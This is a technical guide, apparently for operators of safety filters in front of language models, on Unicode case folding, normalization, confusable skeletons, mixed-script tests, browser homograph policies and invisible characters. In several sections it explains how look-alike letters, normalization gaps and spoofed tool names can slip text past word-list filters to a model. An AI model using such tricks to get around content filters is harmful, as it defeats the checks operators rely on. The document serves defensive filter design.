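Matching against a word list usually ignores case. Unicode's method for this is case folding, which goes further than lowercasing. For instance, it turns the German heiß into heiss, so that it matches HEISS. It also converts every Greek sigma to the same form, while lowercasing gives a capital sigma a different form at the end of a word. In Python, the function is `casefold()`, which *Let’s talk about usernames* recommends over `lower()`.

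The default case-folding rules ignore language. In Turkish, the lowercase form of I is dotless ı, but default folding produces i. The Turkish word for light, ışık, is IŞIK in capitals, which folds to işik and would not match ışık in a word list. The Unicode Consortium lets developers adapt the rules for such cases, and a filter that serves Turkish users needs that adaptation.

Folding can also leave normalized text unnormalized, so the standard's comparison for canonical equivalents normalizes before and after it:

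NFD(toCasefold(NFD(X))) = NFD(toCasefold(NFD(Y)))

To ignore compatibility differences as well, a program must fold case and normalize the text again, because characters such as ㎒ produce capital letters only when decomposed.

NFKC_Casefold combines compatibility decomposition and case folding in one table. The program replaces each character with its entry in the table, then puts the result into NFC. This mapping turns ㎒ into mhz in one pass. The table also deletes default-ignorable characters, which carries its own risks, covered in a later section.

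Unicode designed the mapping for comparing identifiers. It works well for matching against a word list, where the filter needs the mapped string only for the comparison and can then discard it. It removes too much information from text that a classifier or guard model will read. For example, it changes "The US" to "the us", in addition to the damage that NFKC does to numbers.

### Joining and streaming text

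Joining two normalized strings can produce an unnormalized one. For example, a service might check a model's answer piece by piece as it arrives, and one piece might end in "cafe" while the next begins with a combining acute accent. Each piece is in NFC, but the joined text isn't, because NFC would merge the e and the accent. A filter that normalizes only the separate pieces won't match the joined text to "café" on its list.

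Waiting for accents isn't enough to prevent this, because other characters can merge too. For example, the Korean syllable 가 followed by the final consonant ᆨ becomes the single syllable 각. Unicode's data files therefore mark which characters can merge with something before them. The Unicode Consortium describes a buffer that uses this data to hold back text from the last character that never merges backwards until the next such character arrives. In "cafe" the buffer would hold back only the final e. To join two complete strings, a program likewise has to renormalize only a few characters around the join.

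Prompt templates cause the same problem. If a template ends in a letter and the user's message begins with a combining accent, the finished prompt may not be normalized, even though both parts were. The audit record should state whether the service normalizes the parts separately or the finished prompt. Cutting text doesn't cause this problem, because any part of a normalized string is also normalized.

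A buffer also needs an upper limit. The Consortium gives the extreme example of a digit followed by 10,000 umlauts and a dot below, where the program must hold more than 10,000 characters before it can place the dot. The Stream-Safe Text Format inserts an invisible character to cap such runs at 30 marks, a limit that ordinary writing never reaches. The result is not canonically equivalent to the original, so if the filter uses this format, the model should receive the converted text too.

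### Unicode versions

Since version 4.1, Unicode has guaranteed that a string normalizes to the same result in every version that includes all its characters. A filter and a tokenizer built on different versions will therefore always agree about é, but they may disagree about newer characters. Version 18.0 added 13,007 characters in September 2026, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0* (2026). Software built on older data treats these characters as unassigned and leaves them unchanged, even if newer software would decompose or reorder them.

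For systems that can't tolerate this, the standard defines a stricter process that stops with an error at any unassigned character. A chat service using it would reject messages containing a new emoji or currency sign, which seems too strict. Logging the unknown characters is milder and shows the operator when the filter's library needs an update.

An up-to-date library can still contain mistakes. In three scripts, Unicode 16.0 added characters that merge in ways no earlier character did, and shortcuts that used to work can give wrong results for them. An operator can test both the filter's library and the tokenizer's with NormalizationTest.txt, a file of test cases published by Unicode that a correct implementation must pass.

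NFKC_Casefold has a weaker stability guarantee. The list of default-ignorable characters can change between versions, so the Unicode Consortium guarantees a stable result only for strings made of characters allowed in identifiers. The guarantee doesn't cover messages with spaces and punctuation. Applying NFKC and then case folding is stable for all assigned characters under Unicode's policy, but it keeps the invisible characters that NFKC_Casefold deletes. An operator who stores a word list in NFKC_Casefold form should also keep the original entries and regenerate the list whenever the library moves to a new version.

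## Detecting look-alike letters

Normalization doesn't convert Cyrillic а to Latin a, so a filter needs other tests to catch look-alike letters. Unicode Technical Standard 39 describes two main ones. One checks whether two strings look alike, and the other checks whether a string mixes scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic.

The Consortium designed both tests for identifiers, such as usernames and domain names. A filter can also run them on messages, but ordinary sentences cause false alarms that are rare when checking usernames.

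### The skeleton algorithm

The standard comes with a data file, confusables.txt, that gives look-alike characters a common replacement called a prototype. The prototype of Cyrillic а is Latin a. Some prototypes are longer than the character they replace, so œ becomes oe. A character without an entry stays as it is. A program computes the skeleton of a string in four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
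2. Delete all default-ignorable characters, such as zero-width joiners.
3. Replace every remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. If the text contains right-to-left letters, the program first puts the characters into display order. A later section covers this step.

The standard's example compares "paypal" with a version that has Cyrillic а in place of Latin a:

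| | paypal | pаypаl |
|---|---|---|
| Code points | U+0070 U+0061 U+0079 U+0070 U+0061 U+006C | U+0070 U+0430 U+0079 U+0070 U+0430 U+006C |
| After steps 1 and 2 | unchanged | unchanged |
| After step 3 | unchanged | U+0070 U+0061 U+0079 U+0070 U+0061 U+006C |
| After step 4 | unchanged | unchanged |

Both skeletons are "paypal" in Latin letters, so the strings are confusable.

Skeletons are often less readable than this, because some ASCII characters have prototypes too. The digit 1 and capital I both become l, 0 becomes O, and m becomes rn, so the skeleton of "10 minutes" is "lO rninutes". A filter has to convert its word list in the same way, or it will miss "minutes" even in an ordinary message. Even then, some English words have the same skeleton. For example, "modem" and "modern" both become "rnodern", and the abbreviation "AI" has the same skeleton as the name "Al".

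The chat server Ergo uses skeletons to prevent impersonation. It leaves out the mapping from m to rn to reduce false alarms, the developer paultendo writes in *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*. Ergo also folds case only after computing the skeleton, because a capital and its small letter can look like different characters. For example, capital Cyrillic В looks like Latin B, but small в does not look like b.

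Folding case after computing the skeleton can also make a filter miss ordinary capitalized words. "CIRCLE" becomes "ClRCLE" and then "clrcle", which does not match "circle". A word filter should therefore keep its normal case-insensitive search and run the skeleton search as well.

### Mixed scripts and classes of confusables

For the other test, a program looks up which scripts use each character. It then adds any writing systems that combine several scripts, so a Chinese character also counts as Japanese and Korean. Digits, punctuation and other shared characters count as belonging to every script. If A(x) is the resulting set for a character x, the resolved script set of a string is what all its characters have in common:

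R(X) = A(x₁) ∩ A(x₂) ∩ … ∩ A(xₙ)

A string is single-script if all its characters share at least one script, and mixed-script otherwise. The string "pаypаl" is mixed-script because the p is Latin and the а is Cyrillic.

The standard uses the same sets to sort pairs of confusable strings:

| Class | Condition | The standard's example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-script confusables | The two resolved script sets overlap | ljeto, Croatian for summer, with lj as two characters or as the single character ǉ |
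| Mixed-script confusables | The two sets do not overlap | paypal and pаypаl |
| Whole-script confusables | The two sets do not overlap, and each string is single-script | scope in Latin letters and ѕсоре in Cyrillic |

The name "mixed-script confusables" is confusing because it describes the pair of strings, not each string. Neither version of "scope" mixes scripts, but the pair counts as both mixed-script and whole-script confusable.

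The standard also lists several versions of the word "Circle", which show how differently the two tests behave:

| String | What it contains | Mixed-script? | Same skeleton as Circle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| СігсӀе | Cyrillic letters only | no | yes |
| Сirсlе | Latin and Cyrillic letters | yes | yes |
| Circ1e | Latin letters and the digit 1 | no | yes |
| 𝖢𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾 | Mathematical letters | no | yes |

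The mixed-script test flags only one of the four look-alikes of "Circle". Skeletons match all four, but only because the program already has "Circle" to compare them with. A word list supplies such reference words, but a classifier has none, so the mixed-script test is more practical in front of a classifier.

A program can also search for whole-script confusables without a reference word, by checking whether any string in another script has the same skeleton. The Unicode Consortium warns that this search is likely to flag many legitimate strings in both alphabets. For example, it flags the English word "scope" as readily as the Cyrillic string that looks like it. The Consortium suggests taking context into account. A Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" is reasonable in a web address that ends in the Cyrillic .рф but suspicious in one that ends in .com.

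An optional check in the standard tests whether a single language uses all the characters in a string. The Cyrillic "scope" would pass because all five letters belong to the Macedonian alphabet. The check would probably flag the Cyrillic "circle", which combines the Ukrainian і with Ӏ, a letter from languages of the Caucasus.

Digits have their own test, because the Bengali four (৪) looks like an 8. The program identifies each digit's number system by finding that system's zero, and flags a string that mixes systems. In a chat message, this test only makes sense when applied to each number separately, because a Bengali speaker may well write a date in Bengali digits and a phone number in ASCII ones.

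### Restriction levels

The standard grades strings by how freely they mix scripts. In the table below, "Toys-Я-Us" comes from the standard, and the other examples are everyday words.

| Level | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII-Only | ASCII characters | hello |
| Single Script | Any single-script string | café, привет |
| Highly Restrictive | Latin with Japanese, with Korean, or with Chinese and its phonetic symbols | Tシャツ (Japanese for T-shirt) |
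| Moderately Restrictive | Latin with one other script in wide use, except Cyrillic and Greek | T-शर्ट (Hindi for T-shirt) |
| Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | Toys-Я-Us |
| Unrestricted | Any characters | hello world |

"Hello world" is rated Unrestricted, the lowest level, because it contains a space. The first five levels also require every character to be on a list of those permitted in identifiers, and the standard's own list leaves out spaces. An operator who runs an off-the-shelf level detector on whole messages may therefore find that nearly all of them are rated Unrestricted. Switching off the identifier list and testing each word separately fixes this, though the two lowest levels then become identical.

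The fourth level does not allow Latin to be mixed with Cyrillic or Greek, because both share so many letter shapes with Latin. "Pаypаl", which mixes Latin and Cyrillic, is therefore Minimally Restrictive, and a service that accepts only the first four levels would reject it. The service would still accept "scope" spelled entirely in Cyrillic, because that is Single Script.

The latest version of the standard classifies some Chinese words differently. Version 17.0 of *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Davis and Suignard, 2025) classified 卡拉OK (karaoke) as mixed-script because its Chinese and Latin characters had no script in common. Version 18.0 adds a writing system for Traditional Chinese with Latin letters and assigns characters of both scripts to it, so the word is now single-script and moves up from the Highly Restrictive level. This suits ordinary Chinese text better, but it also means that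 a data update can change a mixed-script filter's results without any change to its code.

### Limits of the method

Skeletons are meant only for comparison. The Unicode Consortium calls the output "a hodgepodge of different scripts" and rules out using it to normalize identifiers. In the Russian word сажа (soot), for example, с and а have Latin look-alikes but ж does not, so the skeleton mixes the two alphabets. A classifier has probably seen few such strings in training, so a filter should use the skeleton, like the output of NFKC_Casefold, only to match text against a word list.

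The data also records resemblance as all or nothing. If X looks like Y and Y looks like Z, then X and Z count as confusable too, even if nobody would mix them up. For example, dotless ı and ordinary i count as the same because they look identical under an acute accent, so the Turkish words ılık (lukewarm) and ilik (bone marrow) have the same skeleton. The Consortium considered scoring how close two characters are, but scoring needs more computation and better data, so it chose the simpler method and accepts that the test will sometimes flag too much.

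The data cannot record that two different sequences look the same, because each entry starts from a single character. On some common platforms, for example, the Tamil word shri looks the same when written with either of two letters that normally look quite distinct. Resemblance also depends on the font and the reader. The Consortium checked candidate pairs mainly in the fonts that operating systems use for their menus, and notes that the scripts of South and Southeast Asia need more work.

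The data's most serious limitation for a safety filter is its purpose. Davis and Suignard stated in version 17.0 that collecting "gatekeeper-confusable" strings, which get past an automatic check whether or not they would deceive a careful reader, was not a goal. Version 18.0 drops that sentence, but the Consortium still concentrates on characters allowed in identifiers. A skeleton match is therefore useful evidence that a word imitates another, but the absence of a match is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

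### Russian, Greek and mixed-language messages

The mixed-script test wrongly flags a sentence such as "Я купил iPhone" (I bought an iPhone) because it contains both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Testing each word separately solves this, but some ordinary words also mix scripts. Russian speakers write "SMS-сообщение" for a text message, and English speakers write "β-carotene". Both words get the same restriction level as "pаypаl" spelled with Cyrillic а's.

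Splitting words at hyphens clears these two. It doesn't help with μm, the abbreviation for micrometre, if the writer typed the Greek letter mu.

Skeletons cause a different problem in Russian, where some common words consist entirely of letters with Latin look-alikes. The mappings in the standard's own examples are enough to produce these collisions:

| Russian word | Meaning | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|
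| горе | grief | rope |
| сор | litter | cop |
| расе | race (a case form of раса) | pace |

If an English word list contains "rope", a skeleton search would also match a Russian message containing горе ("grief"). No adjustment to the list can prevent this, because the two words have identical skeletons. In Greek, the problem mainly affects capitals. ΤΟ, a Greek word for "the", looks exactly like the English TO, while the lowercase το and "to" are easier to tell apart. The developer of libu8ident, a library that checks identifiers in program code, called the standard's list of look-alikes "extremely buggy". paultendo reports that the developer found the list needed at least seven exceptions for ASCII characters and 12 for Greek.

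The filter could reduce these errors by adapting the context rule for web addresses. It would ignore a skeleton match if the word and its neighbours are entirely Cyrillic, and act on the match if the word mixes scripts or is surrounded by Latin words. горе would then pass in a Russian sentence, but it would still raise an alarm when quoted in an English one, and a one-word message has no neighbours to check. A match should therefore send the message to a slower check, such as a guard model that reads the original text, rather than block it.

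None of these rules has a known error rate for prose, so operators have to measure the error rates on real messages, separately for each language the service supports.

A filter with a Russian word list must also catch Russian words that contain Latin look-alikes. Skeletons work for this too, as long as the filter converts both the list and the message. Some filters instead replace look-alikes only in the message, so they must convert to the alphabet the message is written in. The text-security library disarm has a separate table for each alphabet, with about 2,063 mappings to Latin and 1,369 to Cyrillic. Applying the Latin table to a Russian message would damage most of its words.

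### Where NFKC and the confusables data disagree

The designer of a filter that uses both NFKC and skeletons has to decide which to apply first, because they sometimes give different replacements for the same character. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* (paultendo, 2026) lists the cases. The clearest is the long s (ſ), which eighteenth-century printers used in words such as "Congreſs". NFKC replaces it with s, the letter it stands for, and the confusables data replaces it with f, the letter it resembles. The other 30 are decorative forms of capital I (16), the digit 0 (7) and the digit 1 (7).

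The original post described these entries as wrong for any system that normalizes its input. After readers responded, paultendo largely withdrew the criticism. A program that runs NFKC first replaces the 31 characters before the lookup, so it never reaches their entries in the confusables data. A program that follows the standard uses NFD, which leaves the characters unchanged, and the entries correctly describe what those characters look like. None of the systems in paultendo's survey, which included Chromium and the Rust compiler, applied NFKC before looking up confusables.

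The correction is right, and in practice the disagreement is smaller than 31 characters. The confusables data treats a plain I, 0 or 1 in the same way as its decorative forms, so for these characters it usually makes no difference whether NFKC has run:

| Order of steps | ſ | 𝐈 | 𝟎 | 𝟏 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton only | f | l | O | l |
| NFKC, then skeleton | s | l | O | l |
| NFKC, lowercasing, then skeleton | s | i | O | l |

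Only the long s depends on NFKC alone. The forms of capital I change only when the filter also lowercases the text before computing the skeleton.

The long s still matters for a word list. paultendo points out that fake usernames don't get through whatever the order of steps, because a sign-up form can reject any name that contains a suspicious character. But a word filter acts only when it finds a match. Without NFKC, the skeleton of "teſt" is "teft", which does not match "test". If the model's tokenizer applies NFKC, this normalization gap lets "test" reach the model.

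For matching against a word list, the sensible order is NFKC, then the skeleton, then case folding, with the same steps applied to the list. To also catch ſ used as an f, a filter can compute a second skeleton without NFKC and accept a match from either skeleton.

Whichever order the operator chooses, the normalization step and the confusables table belong in the same function. paultendo publishes a full table of about 1,400 entries and a reduced table of 613 for use after NFKC. If someone later removed the NFKC step, the reduced table would miss hundreds of characters without producing an error. The standard also requires anyone who claims to follow it with a modified table to list every mapping they added or removed, and an auditor should ask for that list.

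### Changes in Unicode 18.0

Unicode 18.0 was released on 16 September 2026 with the largest changes to this area in some time. In May, the Unicode Consortium (2026) had announced "significant revisions" to the confusables data. According to its *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, the editors removed many unused lines, corrected several entries and worked through part of a large backlog of public suggestions.

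*UTC #186 properties feedback & recommendations* (Scherer and Hadley, 2026) describes, as of January, one group of 23 additions based on suggestions David Corbett sent in 2018 and 2019. Several concern Khmer vowel signs that look the same as two simpler signs typed in sequence. Normalization doesn't merge these spellings, so the new entries should help a Khmer word filter find more of the words on its list.

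Another group covers 25 characters that resemble one or two vertical bars. Most are dandas, the strokes that end sentences in Hindi and many related languages, so the skeleton of a Hindi sentence may now end in the replacement for a vertical bar. A filter should split the text into words before it computes skeletons, so that the replacement doesn't attach to the last word.

The removed lines covered characters that NFD always replaces, such as the Kelvin sign (U+212A), which becomes an ordinary K. Scherer and Hadley report that removing them does not change the algorithm's results, but this is true only for programs that perform step 1. Some tools in paultendo's survey, including the Python library confusable_homoglyphs, look up each character without normalizing it. If their developers rebuild the tables from the new file, these tools will stop recognizing the Kelvin sign as a look-alike.

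The Unicode 18.0 beta notes are not a reliable substitute for the final files. They described the character assignments as stable, with 13,047 new characters and four new scripts. Linuxiac's *Unicode 18.0 Released with 13,007 New Characters* (2026) reports 13,007 new characters and three new scripts in the final release. Chisoi is the script missing from the list in *Unicode 18.0* (2026), a Russian-language announcement.

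The skeleton algorithm is the same in the final standard as in version 17.0, but the beta notes do not list the new rule for Chinese with Latin letters among the security issues. The summary of the standard's changes in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode® 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026) lists only a clarified term and the removal of outdated text. To see what an update will change, an operator should compare the old and new confusables.txt and run both versions on a sample of messages.

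Libraries also adopt new data at different times. ICU, a widely used Unicode library, moved to Unicode 18 on 27 October, about six weeks after its release, according to the Unicode Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026). The disarm library's version 0.10.0 contains data from Unicode 17.0, according to its source file. Two filters in the same service could easily disagree about a word because one has newer data.

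Additions to the data can break a stored word list. NFD splits the Hungarian ő into an o and a double acute accent, and one of the January additions replaces that accent with two single acutes. If an operator stored the skeleton of erdő (forest) under version 17.0 and the filter now uses data with that addition, the new skeleton won't match the stored one. The Consortium warns that skeletons can change between versions and tells developers to recompute any they have stored, so the operator has to keep the original words, as with NFKC_Casefold.

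The filter should also log its data version with each verdict, because without it an auditor may be unable to reproduce the result.

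## How browsers handle look-alike domain names

Browser developers have dealt with look-alike letters for more than twenty years, and Chrome uses both the script tests and the skeletons described above. Their rules work well for domain names but depend on conditions that chat messages mostly lack.

### Punycode and Nameprep

The domain name system, which finds the server behind a name, traditionally handles only ASCII letters, digits and hyphens. An internationalized domain name contains other characters, so the browser has to convert it before looking it up. The browser converts each label (one of the parts separated by dots) individually, using an encoding called Punycode. Punycode keeps the label's ASCII letters and adds a short code that records the other characters and their positions. The prefix `xn--` marks the result. *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*, from the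 documentation of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, gives the example of öbb.at, which becomes `xn--bb-eka.at`. The conversion loses no information, so the browser can always turn the code back into öbb.

The browser also has to normalize the name first, or ÖBB.at and öbb.at could lead to different sites. The first standard for internationalized names, from 2003, used a set of rules called Nameprep. It folded case, applied NFKC and rejected some characters. These rules changed full-width ＯＫ to ok but left Cyrillic а unchanged.

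Nameprep builds on Stringprep, a 2002 standard that also underlies nodeprep, the rules behind the Spotify takeovers. Stringprep leaves look-alikes alone because resemblance depends on the font and the context, which a fixed table cannot take into account. Merging them would also have taken names away from people. If Nameprep had replaced Cyrillic letters with their Latin look-alikes, the Russian word горе (grief) and some Latin string would have become a single name, and whoever registered it first would have owned both.

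Later standards replaced Nameprep but still treat look-alike characters as distinct. Two domain names that look identical can therefore lead to different sites, so the browser has to choose whether to show each label in its original script or in Punycode.

### How the policies changed

In 2002, Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher described the problem in a paper, "The Homograph Attack". They had registered a version of microsoft.com that contained Cyrillic letters. In 2005, when several browsers supported such names, security researchers called the Shmoo Group demonstrated a "paypal.com" with a Cyrillic а and a valid security certificate. One 2005 report to Mozilla, which develops Firefox, described support for these names as a huge security risk and filtering by registrars as possible but very hard.

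Mozilla's developers first wanted to disable internationalized domain names in Firefox 1.0.1. The title of Mozilla's *Display IDN urls as punycode by default (pref controlled)* suggests that they settled for showing them all in Punycode. That stopped look-alike names from deceiving users but made every Russian, Greek or Japanese name unreadable.

Mozilla then drew up a whitelist of top-level domains, such as .at and .de, whose registries (the organisations that run them) had rules against look-alikes. According to Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm*, each registry had to apply in person, and Mozilla several times demanded changes before accepting one. Many never applied, so internationalized names didn't work under their domains. With many new top-level domains on the way, Mozilla added a script-mixing test in 2012 and kept the whitelist alongside it.

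Starting with version 51, Chrome's policy for displaying domain names no longer depended on the user's language settings. In Mozilla's *Consider using ICU's uspoof API in isLabelSafe implementation?*, a Chrome developer proposed aligning Chrome and Firefox. Chrome's planned rules filtered about 2,000 of a million .com names (0.2%), well over 90% of them because of the list of allowed characters. Chromium later moved to the "highly restrictive" level for script mixing, in coordination with Mozilla. The developers noted that the big registries already barred most mixtures with Latin, so the change mainly affected names under domains with laxer rules.

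None of these tests could catch a look-alike name written in a single script. In 2017, the developer Xudong Zheng demonstrated this with a .com name that looked like apple.com but was written entirely in Cyrillic letters. Chrome's developers responded with a rule to show Punycode if every Cyrillic letter in a label belonged to a set of 22 look-alikes and the top-level domain was in ASCII. The rule affected about 2,800 more of the roughly one million internationalized .com names.

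Mozilla declined to follow. Gervase Markham, who was responsible for its policy, set out the reasons in Mozilla's *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux*:

- The rule makes Cyrillic a second-class script, since Latin names face no such restriction.
- Responsible registries already block look-alikes or give them to the same owner, and the rule would punish people who had bought names there in good faith.
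- Markham had not seen anyone lose anything of value to a whole-script imitation, and thought phishers did well enough without them.

Other Mozilla developers disagreed. One objected that registrars had shown no competence so far, and that trusting them would not prevent look-alike subdomains, which a domain's owner can name freely. Daniel Veditz pointed out that nobody knew how many of the 2,800 names were legitimate and how many were demonstrations. Mozilla kept its position. In a statement to the security news site Krebs on Security (2018), it again described registries as best placed to solve the problem.

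Mozilla later changed its policy. In August 2024, a developer announced in Mozilla's *network.IDN_show_punycode stopped working* that a fix for the Cyrillic "apple" was coming, and Firefox now has a rule much like Chrome's. The rule is on by default in *StaticPrefList.yaml*, a file in Debian's copy of the Firefox source. Mozilla's wiki page on the algorithm still describes the old policy, so an auditor should read the code as well.

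Markham's fairness argument was sound, but registries could never cover subdomains, and by Chrome's figures a narrow rule would affect under 0.3% of the names. Chrome's original rule would have turned look-alike names under .ru into Punycode. The current rule exempts .ru and .ua, where Cyrillic is common, which reduces the unfairness further.

### The current checks in order

The table follows Chromium's order. The Firefox column describes version 147, whose code appears in Debian's *nsIDNService.cpp*. Firefox checks its blocklist first, then applies most of its other rules character by character, and checks for whole-script look-alikes last. A label that fails any check appears in Punycode.

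| Check | Chromium | Firefox 147 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed characters | The Unicode security standard's list for identifiers, minus Chromium's own disallowed characters | A blocklist, then the characters allowed in identifiers |
| Script mixing | No mixing of Latin, Cyrillic and Greek; only ASCII Latin letters may appear with Chinese, Japanese or Korean | The same combinations, but any Latin letter may take part |
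| Digits and marks | One number system per label; no repeated combining marks | The same |
| Characters in unusual places | For example, the Catalan middle dot outside l·l | Detailed rules for single characters, some tied to a top-level domain |
| Mixed-script confusables | The standard's general test | No general test, but special rules for some Chinese and Japanese characters |
| Whole-script look-alikes | Several scripts, unless the top-level domain fits the script | Cyrillic and Thai, with a similar exception |
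| Digit look-alikes | No labels made only of digits and their look-alikes | The same |
| Well-known domains | Comparison of skeletons with a list of top domains | None |

Both browsers' whole-script tests examine a label's letters without comparing the label to any particular name. Firefox's list has 28 Cyrillic letters, and a label passes if it contains any letter outside the list. The Russian word сажа (soot) contains ж, which is not on the list, so Firefox would display сажа.com in Cyrillic. All four letters of горе are on the list, so Firefox would display горе.com in Punycode even though горе is an ordinary Russian word. It would display горе.ru in Cyrillic.

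Some of Firefox's other rules depend on the font. Seven Thai letters count as look-alikes only on desktop Linux, and five characters fail only on macOS, because of a font problem.

The browsers differ most in whether they compare a name with well-known domains. Chrome removes accents from the name, computes its skeleton and looks for a match among stored skeletons of popular domains. As a result, it displays googlé.com as Punycode. The Firefox file has no such comparison, and é is a normal Latin letter, so the name passes.

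When Chromium's developers introduced the check, the list held 10,000 domains and took up about 59 kilobytes. They reported in *Add checks against spoofing attempt at top domains* that the check increased the average time to decide how to display a domain from 3.3 to 5.5 microseconds. Removing accents does not turn ł, ø and đ into l, o and d, because Unicode treats the strokes as part of the letter. The developers therefore supplemented Unicode's data by hand with these three mappings and several others for letters that resemble k and n.

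Mozilla has instead restricted some letters to the domains of countries that use them. Firefox accepts the Icelandic letters þ and ð only under .is and .fo, and ə only under Azerbaijan's .az. This approach fails for letters with many legitimate users. A Mozilla developer said in 2024 that there was no general way to block "mozılla.com", with a dotless ı, without breaking Turkic-language names under domains such as .com.

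Comparing names with a list of known ones can avoid that problem, since it affects only names that resemble something on the list, but it misses imitations of names that aren't on the list. In 2020, researchers from the University of Illinois told Mozilla and Chrome's developers that Chrome still displayed some imitations of .gov and .mil names. According to a later report to Mozilla, Firefox and Chrome both displayed rīpple.net, the name of a real phishing site that copied ripple.com. The plain spelling, ripple.net, was for sale at the time, so the phishers could have used that instead.

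Showing a domain name in Punycode is a mild measure because the site still loads. For closer matches, Chrome also shows a full-page warning before the site opens. The warning appears if the name has the same skeleton as one of the top 500 domains or a site the user has recently engaged with. Chrome skips it for sites the user visits often, domains on its own allowlist, safe redirects and names for which the user has already dismissed the warning.

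The warning depends on browsing habits, so one person may see it where another doesn't. Mozilla's policy aimed to avoid such differences. Its developers wanted to protect users and treat all scripts equally, and they concluded that a name that works in one copy of Firefox must work in all of them. Otherwise, Mozilla argued, a name's owner cannot know how many customers will see it correctly.

Even careful rules exclude some languages. An Indonesian registrar sells domain names in Javanese script, but Firefox shows them in Punycode, according to Mozilla's *isLabelSafe (punycode heuristic) should allow Limited_Use scripts*. The Unicode standard classes Javanese as a limited-use script and doesn't recommend its characters for identifiers.

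### Blocking names at the registry

A registry can prevent an imitation before anyone sees it, because it knows every name already registered directly under its domain. Registries usually do this with label generation rules, a machine-readable file that lists the permitted characters, the allowed combinations, and the characters that count as variants of one another. When someone registers a label, the registry can block its variants for everyone or reserve them for the same owner.

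If the rules define Cyrillic р and у as variants of Latin p and y, nobody could obtain .ру in Cyrillic letters, because Paraguay already has .py. An existing Cyrillic name would also block the Latin one, so this rule treats the two alphabets equally, unlike a browser's whole-script test.

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names worldwide, maintains such rules for top-level domains. Its *Root Zone Label Generation Rules for the Cyrillic Script* (2025) is the sixth version and uses Unicode 16.0. These rules apply only to the root zone, which contains the top-level domains, so they do not control what people register under .com. In the 2017 discussion at Mozilla, a commenter complained that ICANN's draft guidelines only allowed registries to block whole-script look-alikes, using "may" instead of "must".

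Registries also need a narrower definition of look-alikes than browsers do, because an applicant cannot register a blocked name. A list of cross-script look-alikes posted to a mailing list of IANA, the body that keeps the internet's central registers, covers letters that are identical or effectively identical in common fonts. It omits pairs that are only similar, such as the digit 1 and the letter l, which the Unicode confusables data includes.

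### What a prompt filter can use

For ordinary prose, very little of this carries over unchanged. A rule that filters 0.2% of domain names sounds almost harmless, but a browser makes one decision about a short name, whereas a message may contain a hundred words. If a rule flagged ordinary words at that rate and independently of each other, the share of 100-word messages with at least one false alarm would be

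1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

The real rate would vary by language, but a low error rate on domain names gives no assurance for messages.

A prompt also has no equivalent of Punycode. When a domain name looks suspicious, a browser can show the encoded form and still open the right site. A filter that replaced suspicious words with code points would make the message harder for the model to understand, and refusing the message inconveniences the user far more than an ugly address does. The encoded form would still help human moderators review flagged messages, so a log could print "p[U+0430]ypal" beside the original.

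Browsers also have a different aim from safety filters. Google describes Chrome's warnings as a way to force attackers to use less convincing look-alikes, which users can then notice. That makes sense when a person reads the address, but an unconvincing look-alike may be just as much of a problem for a filter in front of a language model, because the model may still recognize the word and no person has to be fooled.

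The rules fit much better where a prompt contains names that the operator can list in advance. These include the names of the service's own tools, the labels it uses for system messages, and the account or company names it wants to protect. Let P be the list of protected names and k(s) the skeleton of a name s after removal of accents. The filter should then flag s if

s ∉ P and k(s) = k(p) for some p in P

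The first condition lets the genuine name through, much as Chrome exempts the domains on its list. The second catches imitations without affecting unrelated words in other scripts. The operator can compute the skeletons of P in advance, as Chromium does, and add mappings that Unicode's data lacks, such as ø to o. Some harmless names will still match, so a protected name that is also a common word needs a milder response than blocking.

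An operator that lets outside developers add tools to its service can screen tool names the way a registry screens domain names. The simplest defence is to accept only lowercase ASCII letters, digits and underscores, and to reject any new name whose skeleton matches an existing one. A model would then never have to choose between two tools that both appear to be named "read_file", one of them with a Cyrillic е. Restricting the alphabet is fairer for tool names than for domain names, because developers choose tool names for software and users may never see them.

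Browsers' methods apply most directly to links, since links contain actual domain names. A filter can extract the host name from a link, convert it to ASCII with the same standard browsers use, and compare the result with its list of allowed or blocked domains. The whole-script rule also works, because the link's top-level domain provides context. The service can even use the browsers' fallback and replace a suspicious host name in the text with its Punycode form, and the link will still lead to the same site. It should leave the rest of the address alone, because changing the path can break the link. The same check is worth running on links in the model's answers, where a person will read the name and may click on it.

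Whichever rules an operator adopts need to apply everywhere the domain name appears. In Mozilla's *Status panel shows incorrect domain with certain bidi isolation characters*, a developer worried that different code formatted the address bar and the text shown when a user points at a link, so a fix to one would miss the other. In May 2026, Mozilla (2026) announced a fix for misleading domain names in Firefox for iOS link previews. A chat service has the same problem if it checks links in typed messages but not in uploaded files.

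The rules also need regular maintenance. In February 2026, Apple's browser engine added the letter ĸ to the characters it shows in Punycode (WebKit, *Punycode encode U+0138 in the host of a displayed URL*, 2026). Chromium's developers had already mapped that letter to k when they built their comparison with top domains. Developers can find such omissions with little effort by sharing test cases. Mozilla did this after a report that Firefox displayed the Japanese vowel-lengthening mark ー next to Latin letters, where it resembles a hyphen. According to Mozilla's record of the bug, its developers copied Chromium's rule for the mark and imported Chromium's spoofing tests. They disabled the tests that Firefox did not yet pass, which left them with a list of known differences between the two browsers.

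## Handling invisible characters

Messages can contain characters that, unlike look-alike letters, are invisible on screen. If one appears inside a word, a filter that compares code points against a word list will not match that word. Most of these characters have legitimate uses, so deleting them all damages ordinary text in several languages.

A filter can delete an invisible character, keep it where a language or an emoji needs it, make it visible, or reject the message. The best choice depends on the character and on what happens to the text next.

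### Which characters count as invisible

Unicode gives most of these characters the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point. According to the Unicode Consortium, a program that doesn't support such a character should normally draw nothing, because even a program that does support it shows only its effect on neighbouring characters. The main groups and their uses are:

| Characters | Ordinary use |
|---|---|
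| Zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) and zero-width joiner (U+200D) | Control how letters connect in Persian and many Indian scripts; the joiner also builds emoji |
| Variation selectors | Choose a particular form of the preceding character |
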